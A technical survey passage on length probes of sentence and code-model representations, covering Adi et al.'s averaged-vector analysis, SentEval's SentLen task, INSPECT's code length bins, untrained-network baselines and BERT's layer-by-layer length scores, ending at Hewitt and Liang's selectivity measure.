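# Code Length Prediction and Other Surface Probes of Transformer Representations

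## What a length probe is and how it works

A length probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal vectors to predict the length of an input, such as a sentence, a document or a piece of source code. The model's weights stay fixed while the classifier is trained. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model's vectors hold. Length is a surface property, meaning that one can measure it from the input's tokens without knowing what they mean.

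The first length probes, in 2016, predicted the length of English sentences from their vectors. Karmakar and Robbes (2021) applied the idea to programs in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, with code length prediction as one of four diagnostic tasks. The other three tested syntax, structure and meaning.

### From text to vectors

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, the neural network design behind BERT and GPT. A transformer processes text as subtokens rather than characters. A tokenizer cuts the text into these pieces using a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries, keeping common strings whole and splitting rare ones. *CodeBPE* (Chirkova and Troshin, 2023) explains that code needs subtokens more than prose does because programmers can give variables and functions names of any complexity, so a vocabulary of whole words would miss a large share of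 them, while single characters would make the sequences very long.

Each subtoken has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector, typically a list of 768 values in a model of BERT's size. The number does not directly encode how many characters the subtoken has or which ones they are, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) points out in discussing letter counting.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the base version of BERT. Every layer takes in one vector per subtoken and gives out one vector per subtoken. Attention does the mixing between them. For the subtoken at position $i$, the layer computes a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for every subtoken $j$ that it may draw on, and forms

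$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1,$$

where $v_j$ is a linear transformation of the vector at $j$. The weights come from comparing a "query" vector at $i$ with a "key" vector at $j$ by their dot product. The layer adds $o_i$ to the vector already at position $i$, runs a small network on each position separately, and passes the results upward. In BERT, and in CodeBERT, its counterpart for source code, every subtoken draws on the whole input. In GPT-style models, which researchers call causal or decoder-only, a subtoken draws only on itself and on what came before it.

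Attention takes a weighted mean, which does not preserve the number of vectors averaged, so ten copies of a vector give the same result as twenty. Attention over a whole input also ignores word order unless a positional encoding marks it. BERT and GPT-2 learn a vector for each position up to a maximum (512 in BERT) and add it to the vector of the subtoken at that position before the first layer. Many newer models, including Llama, instead use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so that their dot product depends on how far apart the two subtokens are. Both schemes can leave traces of position, and with them traces of length, in the vectors of higher layers.

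### The probing procedure

The researcher starts with inputs of known length and sorts them into bins. Karmakar and Robbes spread 10,000 Java methods (functions) evenly across five bins: 0–50 tokens, 50–100 and so on. *INSPECT* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2023) has a larger suite of fifteen tasks. It keeps the five length classes and uses 60% of the methods to train the probe, 20% to tune it and 20% for the final test.

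Each method goes through the model once, with the weights frozen, and the researcher saves one vector $h$ from each layer. The probe then computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

With five bins and 768 values in $h$, the matrix $W$ has 5 × 768 entries and $b$ has five, for a total of 3,845 parameters, compared with roughly a hundred million in the model. Computing $Wh + b$ gives each bin a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the correct bin tends to get the highest probability. The researcher judges the probe by its accuracy on test methods that were not used in training, then repeats the process at each layer with a new $W$ and $b$ to get a curve of accuracy against depth. Karmakar and Robbes, borrowing from Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, compare the probes to thermometers at several places in the same body.

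It may not be obvious how a linear formula can sort a quantity into intervals. Suppose that there is one direction in the vector space along which a value $z$, a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, roughly equals the length. Give the five bins the scores

$$0,\quad z-50,\quad 2z-150,\quad 3z-300,\quad 4z-500.$$

The first score is highest when $z$ is under 50, the second between 50 and 100, the third between 100 and 150, and so on. For a method of 16 tokens, the first two scores are 0 and −34, so the probe predicts the first bin. A single direction is therefore enough to separate the bins, and in this sense a successful linear probe shows that length is easy to extract.

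A linear probe cannot read some arrangements. If two entries of $h$ have the same sign for short inputs and opposite signs for long ones, no flat boundary separates the two groups. A probe with one hidden layer can separate them. It first computes intermediate values from $h$, typically setting the negative ones to zero, and then applies the linear formula to those values, which allows its boundaries to bend. With 100 intermediate values, it has about 77,000 adjustable numbers. Karmakar and Robbes chose the linear version for *INSPECT* because a stronger probe may learn to solve the task instead of finding the answer in the vectors. In practice, the choice often makes little difference. *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code* (2022) ran its tests with both linear probes and a three-layer network and found similar results.

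### One Java method and its several lengths

Take a method that adds two integers:

```java
int add_numbers(int a, int b) { return a + b; }
```

It has 47 characters, counting spaces. A compiler first splits the text into the units of Java's grammar, here called lexer tokens. There are 16: the word `int` three times, the name `add_numbers`, the keyword `return`, the variables `a` and `b` twice each, the plus sign, and six brackets and punctuation marks. Spacing doesn't change this count. Li, Deng and Nie (2025) note in *TokDrift* that a compiler always reads `x+1` as three tokens, however a programmer formats it.

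A language model's tokenizer splits text by frequency rather than grammar, so the third count depends on which tokenizer is used. Hugging Face's *Training a new tokenizer from an old one* shows GPT-2's tokenizer output for a Python function that is also called `add_numbers`. The tokenizer splits the name into `add`, `_`, `n` and `umbers`, and makes almost every space of indentation a separate subtoken. The Java method has 19 subtokens when split the same way. Writing the method over three lines, with the usual four spaces before `return`, changes two of the three counts.

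| Unit | On one line | On three lines |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 47 | 51 |
| Lexer tokens | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-2 subtokens | 19 | 24 |

Karmakar and Robbes counted tokens with ANTLR, a tool that builds lexers from grammars, so the method has length 16 and belongs in the first bin. If they had counted characters with the same bin edges, a line break and some indentation would have moved it to the second bin.

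In real code, the number of lexer tokens and the number of subtokens differ even more, and either can be larger. Long names raise the subtoken count. Babii (2020), in *codeprep/api/text.py*, the documented source of a tool for preparing code, gives the example of a Java method name, `test_WordUeberraschungPrinter`, which is one lexer token but 11 subtokens with one vocabulary and 15 with a smaller one. Punctuation can lower the count, because many tokenizers merge a run of brackets and semicolons into a single subtoken. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, found that the right edge of a punctuation mark in Java falls inside a larger subtoken between 61% and 65% of the time for six of the seven tokenizers they tried, and 25% of the time for Gemma's. Chirkova and Troshin found that allowing such merges, and changing nothing else, cut the average sequence from 97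 subtokens to 80.7.

The labels in the code length task count lexer tokens, while the model holds one vector per subtoken. Even if a vector recorded the exact number of subtokens, a probe reading it would still put some methods in the wrong bin, mostly those near a bin's edge. A score below 100% therefore need not mean that the model has lost information about the length of its input.

### Where the vector comes from

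A BERT-style model adds a special token at each end of the input, so a method of 19 subtokens becomes 21 vectors at every layer. The probe takes one of these vectors. The place it comes from is called the readout point, and the choice affects what a length probe could find.

*INSPECT* uses the summary token that BERT-style models put at the start of the input (CLS in BERT). In BERT, this token's vector is meant to represent the whole input, and it can draw on every subtoken because attention runs in both directions.

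Causal models have no such token, so people who probe them often use the last one. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) gives the usual reason: only the last token's vector can incorporate information from the whole input, so it can serve as a summary. The last token's position also equals the input's length, which makes it a convenient place to look for length, but a probe may succeed there just by reading the position. The first token can't be used to predict length, because later tokens can't influence its vector, which is the same however many subtokens follow.

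The remaining option is to average. For an input of $T$ subtokens the probe receives

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t,$$

the rule that *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) sets against the last-token rule $\bar h = h_T$. *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code* averages too. Dividing by $T$ removes the plainest trace of length, a sum that grows with every token. Any length that a probe recovers from an average has to come from the make-up of the vectors.

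*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) measured how much the choice of readout rule matters for properties other than length. It compared 19 rules on 17 concepts, such as academic tone and toxicity, in three causal models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best rule averaged 0.780 and the last token 0.764, with the first token near the bottom. Those gaps are modest, but for length the readout point determines whether the answer is available at all, so length scores from different readout points are not directly comparable.

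### What to compare the score with

An accuracy of 70% means little unless we know how accurate guessing without looking at the input would be. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. With five bins that hold equal numbers of examples, it is 20%, which Karmakar and Robbes report as the "naive" figure next to their results. When a probe predicts a number instead of a bin, a constant guess serves as the baseline. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trains linear probes to predict how many tokens a model has left to generate and compares their predictions with a constant guess of the median.

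Beating that baseline shows that the vectors carry information about length, but not that the model learned to encode it. Testing this requires an untrained-model baseline, where the same probe is trained on vectors from a model with the same architecture but random weights. This random network has the same positional encoding and attention pattern as the trained one, which can be enough to produce a high score for length. Only the margin over the untrained model is evidence of what training contributed.

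A length-only baseline is a control for probes that predict properties other than length. For a probe that predicts cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a method, the baseline is a second classifier whose only input is the method's length. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the vectors represent complexity.

### Why probe for something so easy to count

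Counting the tokens in a method takes one line of code and no neural network. Karmakar and Robbes conjectured in 2021 that length "should be easy to predict" for a model that receives the code as a sequence of tokens. Their later paper, *INSPECT*, says more cautiously that the task only appears trivial. The length of the sequence is obvious because it contains $T$ vectors, but the probe receives only one fixed-size vector, not the text. BERT was trained to fill in masked words and judge whether two sentences belonged together, and neither task requires a token count. Experiments are needed to tell whether the summary vector encodes length, and for code models the probe's accuracy was far above 20%.

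The task's triviality also makes it useful. Because the right answer is always known, a length probe is an easy way to check the probing code for bugs. Software usually pads short inputs with dummy tokens so that every input in a batch has the same length, and a faulty script will save the vector of the last dummy token instead of the last real one. Labels can also become misaligned with their vectors. If a length probe on a BERT-style model scores 20%, such a bug is a more likely explanation than a model that encodes nothing about length, and it is better to find the bug here than in a task where nobody knows what score to expect.

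Length also provides a reference point for judging harder tasks. Karmakar and Robbes kept it in *INSPECT* because it depends less on knowledge of code than any other task, and so helps "to frame the performance of the other tasks". If a probe can predict length well from a model's vectors but can barely predict complexity, the weak result isn't because the vectors were too poor to read anything from. The two results need to be compared with care, since the complexity task has ten classes and a chance level of 10%.

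Length can also be a confound, allowing a probe for another property to succeed without detecting that property. For example, long methods tend to be complex. While designing *INSPECT*, Karmakar and Robbes saw that a probe predicting complexity as a number could score "deceptively well" by giving every large method a high value, so they switched to exact classes to make this harder. For the concepts in *PoolBench* that depend on particular marker words, Agarwal paired each passage with a version in which the markers are removed or replaced, and the two may differ by no more than 25 tokens.

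*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tested whether sentence vectors reflect the number of separate propositions in a sentence, and its results show how well the length shortcut can work. Token count alone had a correlation of 0.810 with the correct proposition count, higher than two of the three probes. With length held constant, the probes kept correlations of 0.40 to 0.49, while the rule-based proposition counters included for comparison fell to zero or below. The probes were therefore picking up something besides length, but the raw correlations could not distinguish them from a token counter.

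## 2016–2018: Sentence length in averaged and recurrent vectors

Before transformers, engineers usually turned a sentence into a single vector by averaging its word vectors or by running a recurrent network over it. They judged these vectors by how well they worked in tasks such as sentiment classification, which revealed little about what the vectors contained. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) proposed testing for simpler properties: the sentence's length, its words and their order. They assumed that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from the vector, the vector doesn't encode that property, or at least not in a useful way.

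For the length test, Adi and colleagues took 200,000 Wikipedia sentences of 5 to 70 words and used 150,000 to train the probe, 25,000 to tune it and 25,000 to test it. All the sentences came from the encoders' training text, because they wanted to examine what were presumably the encoders' best vectors. They sorted the sentences by length into eight bins. Seven were four or five words wide (5–8, 9–12 and so on up to 30–33), and the last held sentences of 34 to 70 words. Always guessing the most common bin, 5–8 words, gives an accuracy of 20.1%. The probe had one hidden layer, as wide as the sentence vector.

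The recurrent encoder was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a state vector after each word. Adi and colleagues trained it as part of an autoencoder. One LSTM compresses the sentence into its final state, and another is trained to reconstruct the sentence from that state alone. When the state had enough dimensions, the probe predicted the sentence's length bin from it with 82% to 87% accuracy. This is not very surprising, since the second LSTM has to stop at the right point. From 300 dimensions upward, accuracy stayed roughly level while the reconstructions kept improving, so length seems to take up little of the vector's capacity.

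Shuffling the words of each sentence barely changed how accurately the probe predicted length from the LSTM's vectors. With skip-thought, a recurrent encoder trained to predict the neighbouring sentences, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 68.2%, so the probe's performance there depended partly on normal English word order.

Adi and colleagues took word2vec vectors, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that tend to appear near it, and averaged them over the sentence. The probe predicted length from these averages with an accuracy of 45% to 65%, depending on the number of dimensions. This surprised them because the sentence representation is only an average of word vectors, and they wrote that they "did not expect it to encode length at all".

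Averaged vectors might encode sentence length through vocabulary if some words appear mostly in long sentences and their vectors shift the average. To test this, Adi and colleagues replaced each word with a random one from the dictionary and repeated the length test. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the identity of the words could not be the main source of the length information. They then plotted the norm of the averaged vectors (their distance from the origin) against sentence length and found that the norm shrinks as sentences get longer.

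### Why averaging leaves a trace of length

Adi and colleagues pointed out that this is expected if word vectors are random draws with values centred near zero, because the average of many draws usually lies closer to zero than the average of a few.

Treat the $n$ words of a sentence as independent draws $v_1, \dots, v_n$ from a distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Write each one as $v_i = \mu + e_i$, where $e_i$ is the word's own deviation from the mean. The average is then $\bar v = \mu + \bar e$, and its squared norm is

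$$\|\bar v\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + 2\,\mu \cdot \bar e + \|\bar e\|^2.$$

The middle term has an expected value of zero. The last term expands into products of pairs of deviations:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar e\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\mathbb{E}[e_i \cdot e_j] = \frac{1}{n^2}\, n\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}.$$

The deviations of different words are independent, so the products with $i \neq j$ average out to zero. That leaves $n$ terms, each equal to $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, the variance summed over all dimensions. The result is

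$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar v\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}.$$

The deviations partly cancel, and they cancel more completely as the number of words grows, so the average approaches the mean that all words share.

*All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) reports the average norm of several sets of 300-dimensional word vectors and the norm of each set's mean vector. For skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, the type of word2vec vector that Adi and colleagues used, the average norm is 2.32 and the norm of the mean is 1.25. Squaring both and subtracting gives $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) \approx 5.38 - 1.56 = 3.82$. For GloVe vectors, the norms are 8.30 and 3.15, so $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is about 59. These estimates are rough because the squared average norm is slightly smaller than the average squared norm, and because Mu and Viswanath averaged over the vocabulary, where a rare word counts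 as much as "the".

| Words in the average | Skip-gram: expected squared norm | Square root | GloVe: expected squared norm | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.53 | 21.7 | 4.66 |
| 20 | 1.75 | 1.32 | 12.9 | 3.59 |
| 70 | 1.62 | 1.27 | 10.8 | 3.28 |
| Limit for very long inputs | 1.56 | 1.25 | 9.9 | 3.15 |

Lengthening a sentence from 5 words to 20 lowers the expected squared norm of its averaged skip-gram vector by 0.57, but adding another 50 words lowers it by only 0.14. The squared norm of the mean word vector sets a floor, and a 70-word sentence is already close to it. Adi and colleagues assumed a mean near zero, in which case the norm would keep shrinking toward zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, though each extra word would still change it less than the one before.

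The flattening matters because individual sentences scatter around the expected value. The term $2\,\mu \cdot \bar e$ averages zero but varies between sentences, and its standard deviation falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. At the centres of the bins used in the test, the expected squared norms for 5–8 and 9–12 words differ by 0.22, while those for 26–29 and 30–33 words differ by 0.018. The gap shrinks about thirteenfold while the scatter only halves, so the bins for long sentences overlap far more. In Adi and colleagues' plot, the norm likewise falls steeply for short sentences and then levels off. A version of the same effect occurs in transformers, where attention is also an average.

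### Length in the SentEval suite

Two years later, *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) turned the idea into a standard test. Its ten probing tasks became part of SentEval, a public toolkit for evaluating sentence vectors. The length task, SentLen, uses sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books, with 100,000 for training and 10,000 each for tuning and testing. The probe must place each sentence in one of six length bins. For instance, "I can't wait to show you and Mr. Taylor" belongs in the bin for 9–12 words.

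The chance level is slightly unclear. It would be 16.7% for six bins with equal numbers of sentences, but Conneau and colleagues list a majority baseline of 20.0%. *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks* (Perone, Silveira and Paula, 2018) reports 17.07% for random vectors, which fits six equal bins. The difference is too small to affect any of the results below.

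SentLen is still in use. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) applied it to a new sentence encoder, and *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) applied it to the last token of language models, with only three classes (short, medium and long). Scores from the three-class version are higher than they would be with six classes, so they shouldn't be compared directly with the 2018 figures.

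The other nine tasks cover word content, syntax and meaning, and Conneau and colleagues tried to stop probes from using sentence length to solve them. This risk was clearest in the tree-depth task. A parse tree divides a sentence into phrases, then divides those into smaller phrases, down to the words. Its depth is the length of the longest path from top to bottom. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so in an ordinary sample a probe could predict depth fairly well from length alone.

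Conneau and colleagues chose their sentences so that tree depth and sentence length were no longer correlated. They included long sentences with shallow trees, such as one of 22 tokens whose tree is only five levels deep because much of it is a list ("my past, my fears, and my thoughts"). The probe's task was to classify each sentence by tree depth, with eight classes for depths 5 to 12.

They checked that this had worked by training a linear classifier whose only input was the number of words. It scored 18.1% on tree depth, compared with 17.9% for always guessing the most common class. The best translation encoder's 52.3% on the same task must therefore come from something other than length.

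| Task | Majority baseline | Length only |
|---|---|---|
| Tree depth | 17.9% | 18.1% |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0% | 56.5% |
| Number of the subject | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| Two adjacent words swapped | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| One word replaced by another | 50.0% | 50.2% |

Sentence length helps a little in predicting tense and nearly doubles the baseline score for top-level phrases, but the encoders score far higher on both tasks. A stricter control is to compare only sentences of exactly the same length. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* did this for proposition counts, and its probes still picked the sentence with more propositions 67% to 71% of the time, where chance is 50%.

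### What the architecture supplies before training

Conneau and colleagues also ran the probes on three encoder architectures with random weights, all given the same fixed fastText word vectors. Two were bidirectional LSTMs, which read the sentence from both ends and produce one vector per word. BiLSTM-last keeps only the final vector. BiLSTM-max takes the largest value in each dimension across all the word positions.

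The remaining architecture, the gated ConvNet, is a convolutional network with eight layers, each of which combines the vectors of three neighbouring words. After the last layer, it takes the maximum over all words, as BiLSTM-max does. Unlike the LSTMs, it adds a positional encoding to each word vector at the input.

| Training | BiLSTM-last | BiLSTM-max | Gated ConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.3% |
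| Reproducing the sentence (autoencoder) | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Writing out its parse tree | 94.0% | 93.3% | 96.5% |
| Translating English to French | 83.5% | 80.1% | 84.8% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 75.9% | 71.7% | 73.8% |
| Predicting the next sentence (skip-thought) | 68.1% | 66.0% | 79.1% |

Untrained encoders score between 36.7% and 90.3% on SentLen, while a plain average of the fastText vectors scores 66.6%. The untrained BiLSTM-last, at 36.7%, does much worse than this average, possibly because a random LSTM's state mostly reflects the last few words it read.

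Taking a maximum helps because the maximum tends to increase with the number of words. If the values at each word were independent draws from a bell curve, the largest of 5 would average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 20 would average 1.87. The values in an LSTM are not independent, but a similar tendency would explain much of the gap between 36.7% and 73.3%.

The 90.3% comes from the only encoder that receives position as an input, so it does not describe random networks in general. A sentence of 25 words includes the encodings of positions 21 to 25, which never occur in a sentence of 20 words, and taking the maximum carries them into the final vector. Conneau and colleagues did not run the network without positional encodings, so their results don't show exactly how much these encodings contribute to the score. But BiLSTM-max, which takes a maximum without positional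 encodings, scores 17 points lower.

The translation ConvNet's 84.8% accuracy is well above the 20% chance level, but it does not show that training taught the network to represent length, because the untrained network scored 90.3%. The ConvNets trained to translate into German and Finnish also ended slightly below the untrained score, at 89.6% and 89.3%. By contrast, translation training raised BiLSTM-last's accuracy from 36.7% to 83.5%. Similar probe scores can therefore reflect learning in one architecture and a positional artefact in another.

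The autoencoders reach about 99% whatever their architecture, well above the 82% to 87% that Adi and colleagues found. The two tests differ in many ways, including maximum sentence length (28 words against 70), so the higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the encoders are better. The autoencoders are among the worst at the word-content task, where the probe has to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contains. BiLSTM-last scores 23.3% there after autoencoder training and 43.8% with random weights. An autoencoder needs the words to reproduce the sentence, so Conneau and colleagues suggest that it stores them in a form too complex for the probe to read, though length apparently stays easy to read.

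### Norm or direction?

These datasets can test a prediction that follows from the derivation above. The expected value of the averaged vector is $\mu$ for every $n$, and only its scatter around $\mu$ depends on the number of words. If sentences were random draws of words, the weighted sums in a linear probe would have the same expected value for short and long sentences. The linear probe would then do no better than guessing, while a probe with a hidden layer could still detect the norm.

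On averaged vectors, linear probes are less accurate than probes with a hidden layer, but still well above chance. Removing the hidden layer lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 54.8% on Conneau and colleagues' fastText averages. In Perone and colleagues' tests, it lowered accuracy from 53.0% to 34.9% for word2vec and from 73.0% to 60.3% for GloVe. In real sentences, both the direction and the norm of the average vector must therefore vary with length. Punctuation is a likely reason the direction varies, although neither paper tested this. Most sentences have one full stop regardless of length, so its vector makes up a fifth of the average in a five-token sentence and a twentieth in a twenty-token sentence.

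Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, tested norm and direction separately. They used the SentEval tasks and two kinds of averaged sentence vector, one from GloVe word vectors and one from the last layer of BERT. In one condition they gave every vector a random norm but kept its direction. In the other they replaced every vector with a random one that had the original norm. They then trained a new probe with one hidden layer on the altered vectors, repeating each run 50 times. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

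| Property | Vectors | Intact | Direction only | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | GloVe | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.548 |
| Sentence length | BERT | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.505 |
| Tree depth | GloVe | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.514 |
| Tree depth | BERT | 0.775 | 0.771 | 0.500 |
| Top-level phrases | GloVe | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.533 |
| Top-level phrases | BERT | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.509 |
| Two adjacent words swapped | GloVe | 0.502 | 0.503 | 0.499 |
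| Two adjacent words swapped | BERT | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.556 |

A sentence vector's direction holds nearly all of its information about length and the other properties. The norm of a GloVe average holds some information about length, and the norm of a BERT average holds more about swapped words than about length. Klubička and Kelleher suggest that BERT's norm reflects the presence of words that don't fit their context.

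The norm-only scores probably understate how much information about sentence length the norm contains. The probe had to work out the norm from 300 random values for GloVe or 768 for BERT, which is hard for a small network. For GloVe, the norm's correlation with the length class is −0.38, so it contains a fair amount of this information.

The experiment shows that a probe doesn't need the norm, which Adi and colleagues thought was one of the main reasons for the averages' success. It leaves open whether averaging is the source of the length information, because the cancellation that shrinks the norm also changes the direction. As the deviations cancel, the average moves towards the common mean $\mu$. With the GloVe figures from Mu and Viswanath, the typical angle between the two is about 47° for 5 words, 29° for 20 and 16° for 70. A probe can use that angle even when the norm is scrambled.

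Klubička and Kelleher argue that Adi and colleagues' explanation doesn't apply to BERT because BERT's values are not centred on zero. By the formula, a large mean would weaken the norm signal but not remove it. A more serious problem is that BERT computes each token's vector from all the others, so the vectors are far from independent. BERT's norm has a correlation of only −0.10 with length, yet a probe can predict length almost perfectly from the vector's direction, so that information must come from something other than the final averaging.

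### Do good encoders discard length?

Conneau and colleagues tracked probing accuracy as the BiLSTM-max encoder learned to translate. Its translations kept improving, and most probing scores rose quickly and then levelled off, but SentLen accuracy fell. In their conference slides, they note that it was the only score to decrease.

They also compared more than 40 sentence encoders on the probing tasks and on downstream tasks, which are practical uses of sentence vectors such as classifying sentiment or judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Encoders with higher SentLen scores tended to do worse on most of the downstream tasks, while those with higher word content scores tended to do better on all of them.

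Conneau and colleagues connect the two findings. They argue that the number of words in a sentence doesn't indicate its meaning, so an encoder that picks up deeper properties will "tend to forget about this superficial feature" and use its capacity for something better. A low SentLen score would then be a mild sign of quality.

The decline during training is modest. BiLSTM-max scored 73.3% before training and 80.1% at the end of its French translation training. Accuracy must therefore have risen above 80.1% early on and then fallen, but length can still be predicted more accurately from the trained encoder than from the random one.

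The correlation is harder to interpret because the encoders were trained on different tasks. Autoencoders and encoders trained to output parse trees need to encode length, and they also do poorly on sentiment. Their BiLSTM-max versions score 68.3% and 65.2% on movie reviews, against 79.2% for the version trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Encoders like these would produce a negative correlation even if encoding length did not hurt performance. The argument that encoding length uses up capacity is also weak, because one direction is enough to separate the length bins and the vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

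Perone and colleagues soon found a counterexample in ELMo, a recurrent language model that gives a word different vectors in different sentences. They averaged its word vectors over each sentence, using all three of its layers. Of the eleven kinds of sentence vector they tested, this had the highest SentLen accuracy, 89.3%, and ELMo also came first in five of the nine downstream classification tasks. They attribute this to ELMo's layers working at different levels, so a vector built from all of them can keep superficial features alongside deep ones.

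Their own scores give this some support. Using only the top layer of the same ELMo model lowers SentLen accuracy from 89.0% to 78.2%, but accuracy on movie reviews barely changes, from 79.7% to 79.4%. Some of the drop in SentLen accuracy may be due to vector size, since the single-layer vector has a third as many values. Either way, sentiment accuracy did not improve when the vector held less information about length.

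Across all eleven kinds of vector, the sign of the relationship between SentLen and task performance depends on the task. The rank correlation is about +0.6 for accuracy on movie reviews and about −0.4 for the 2013 edition of a sentence-similarity benchmark. Eleven data points can't establish much, but the difference has a plausible explanation. For movie reviews, Perone and colleagues trained a classifier on the vectors, and a classifier can learn to ignore the directions that encode sentence length. For the similarity benchmark, they compared the raw vectors by the angle between them, so any difference in sentence length affects the result. A good encoder may not need to discard sentence length, but doing so probably helps when the vectors are compared directly.

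More recent work on large language models fits the general idea that deeper processing displaces surface information. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five models of roughly seven billion parameters. They estimated how many independent features are needed to describe the vectors at each layer, and found that this number peaks in the early to middle layers of most of the models. Around the peak, the inputs with similar vectors were no longer the ones that had been similar at the input layer, which suggests that the model had replaced surface information with something more abstract. Probes for syntax and meaning also began to do well there. But every input in the geometric analysis was 20 tokens long, so that analysis can't show whether information about length is also lost. SentLen scores for individual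 BERT layers provide more direct evidence.

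## 2018–2021: What a probe's accuracy can and cannot show

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran the ten SentEval tasks on the summary token from each of the twelve layers of BERT's base model. They repeated the tests on an untrained copy with random weights. Their results table gives the trained model's accuracy and the difference between it and the untrained copy's accuracy, so subtracting the difference gives the untrained score.

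| Layer | Trained BERT, SentLen | Difference | Untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9% | +2.0 | 91.9% |
| 2 | 95.9% | +3.4 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 96.2% | +3.9 | 92.3% |
| 4 | 94.2% | +2.3 | 91.9% |
| 5 | 92.0% | +0.5 | 91.5% |
| 6 | 88.4% | −3.0 | 91.4% |
| 7 | 83.7% | −7.7 | 91.4% |
| 8 | 82.9% | −8.1 | 91.0% |
| 9 | 80.1% | −11.1 | 91.2% |
| 10 | 77.0% | −14.0 | 91.0% |
| 11 | 73.9% | −17.0 | 90.9% |
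| 12 | 69.5% | −21.4 | 90.9% |

At layer 3, the probe on trained BERT beats the 20% majority baseline by 76 points, but the probe on the random network beats it by 72. Training therefore adds only four points, although this halves the probe's errors, from 7.7% of sentences to 3.8%. The table doesn't report variation across random initialisations, so the half-point difference at layer 5 may be noise.

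Passing through twelve random layers lowers the probe's accuracy by only about a point, so training, rather than depth alone, must explain the loss of length information in the trained model's upper layers. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that a trained model stores more complex information at the expense of basic surface features, much as Conneau and colleagues had argued for recurrent encoders. But the loss may be confined to the summary token. Klubička and Kelleher could predict length almost perfectly from an average of BERT's last-layer vectors, though they used a different probe and a different measure.

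Jawahar and colleagues' main conclusion is that BERT holds surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning in the upper layers. The untrained scores show that, for length, this pattern arises mostly because the upper layers lose information that an untrained network has in every layer, while the lower layers add little.

Probes cannot recover every property from a model with random weights. On the word-content task, where the probe picks one of 1,000 words, its accuracy never exceeds 0.5% on untrained BERT but reaches 69.8% on the trained model.

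### Why random networks score well

Researchers were already asking in 2018 what a probe's score on a random network means. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, studied this with part-of-speech tagging and supertagging, two tasks that label individual words. Supertagging gives each word a much finer label for its grammatical role. Probes on an untrained LSTM scored within 3 points of those on the best language model in part-of-speech tagging and within 8 in supertagging.

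When Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on only 1% of the sentences, the untrained LSTM's part-of-speech accuracy fell from about 94% to 74.5%. That is worse than giving every word its most common tag, which scores 81.8%. The best trained model still reached about 95%. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a random LSTM preserves the identity of nearby words, which would let a probe with enough data memorise combinations of words and their tags. To check, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word, and probes on the untrained LSTMs did better than those on any trained LSTM.

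In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) found the same weakness in the test data. In one standard part-of-speech dataset, 97% of the test items also occur in the training data, always with the same label. After they removed such items, random encoders lost more accuracy than trained ones on 11 of 17 datasets.

Memorisation is a poor explanation for the 91% accuracy on length from untrained BERT, because whole sentences seldom recur and remembering which words appeared together does not give the length of a new sentence. The accuracy therefore reflects something that the architecture puts into the vector. A strong random baseline casts doubt on the probe when the task is part-of-speech tagging, but for length it mainly casts doubt on the idea that the model had to learn anything.

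### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a direct test of how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "run" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

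$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

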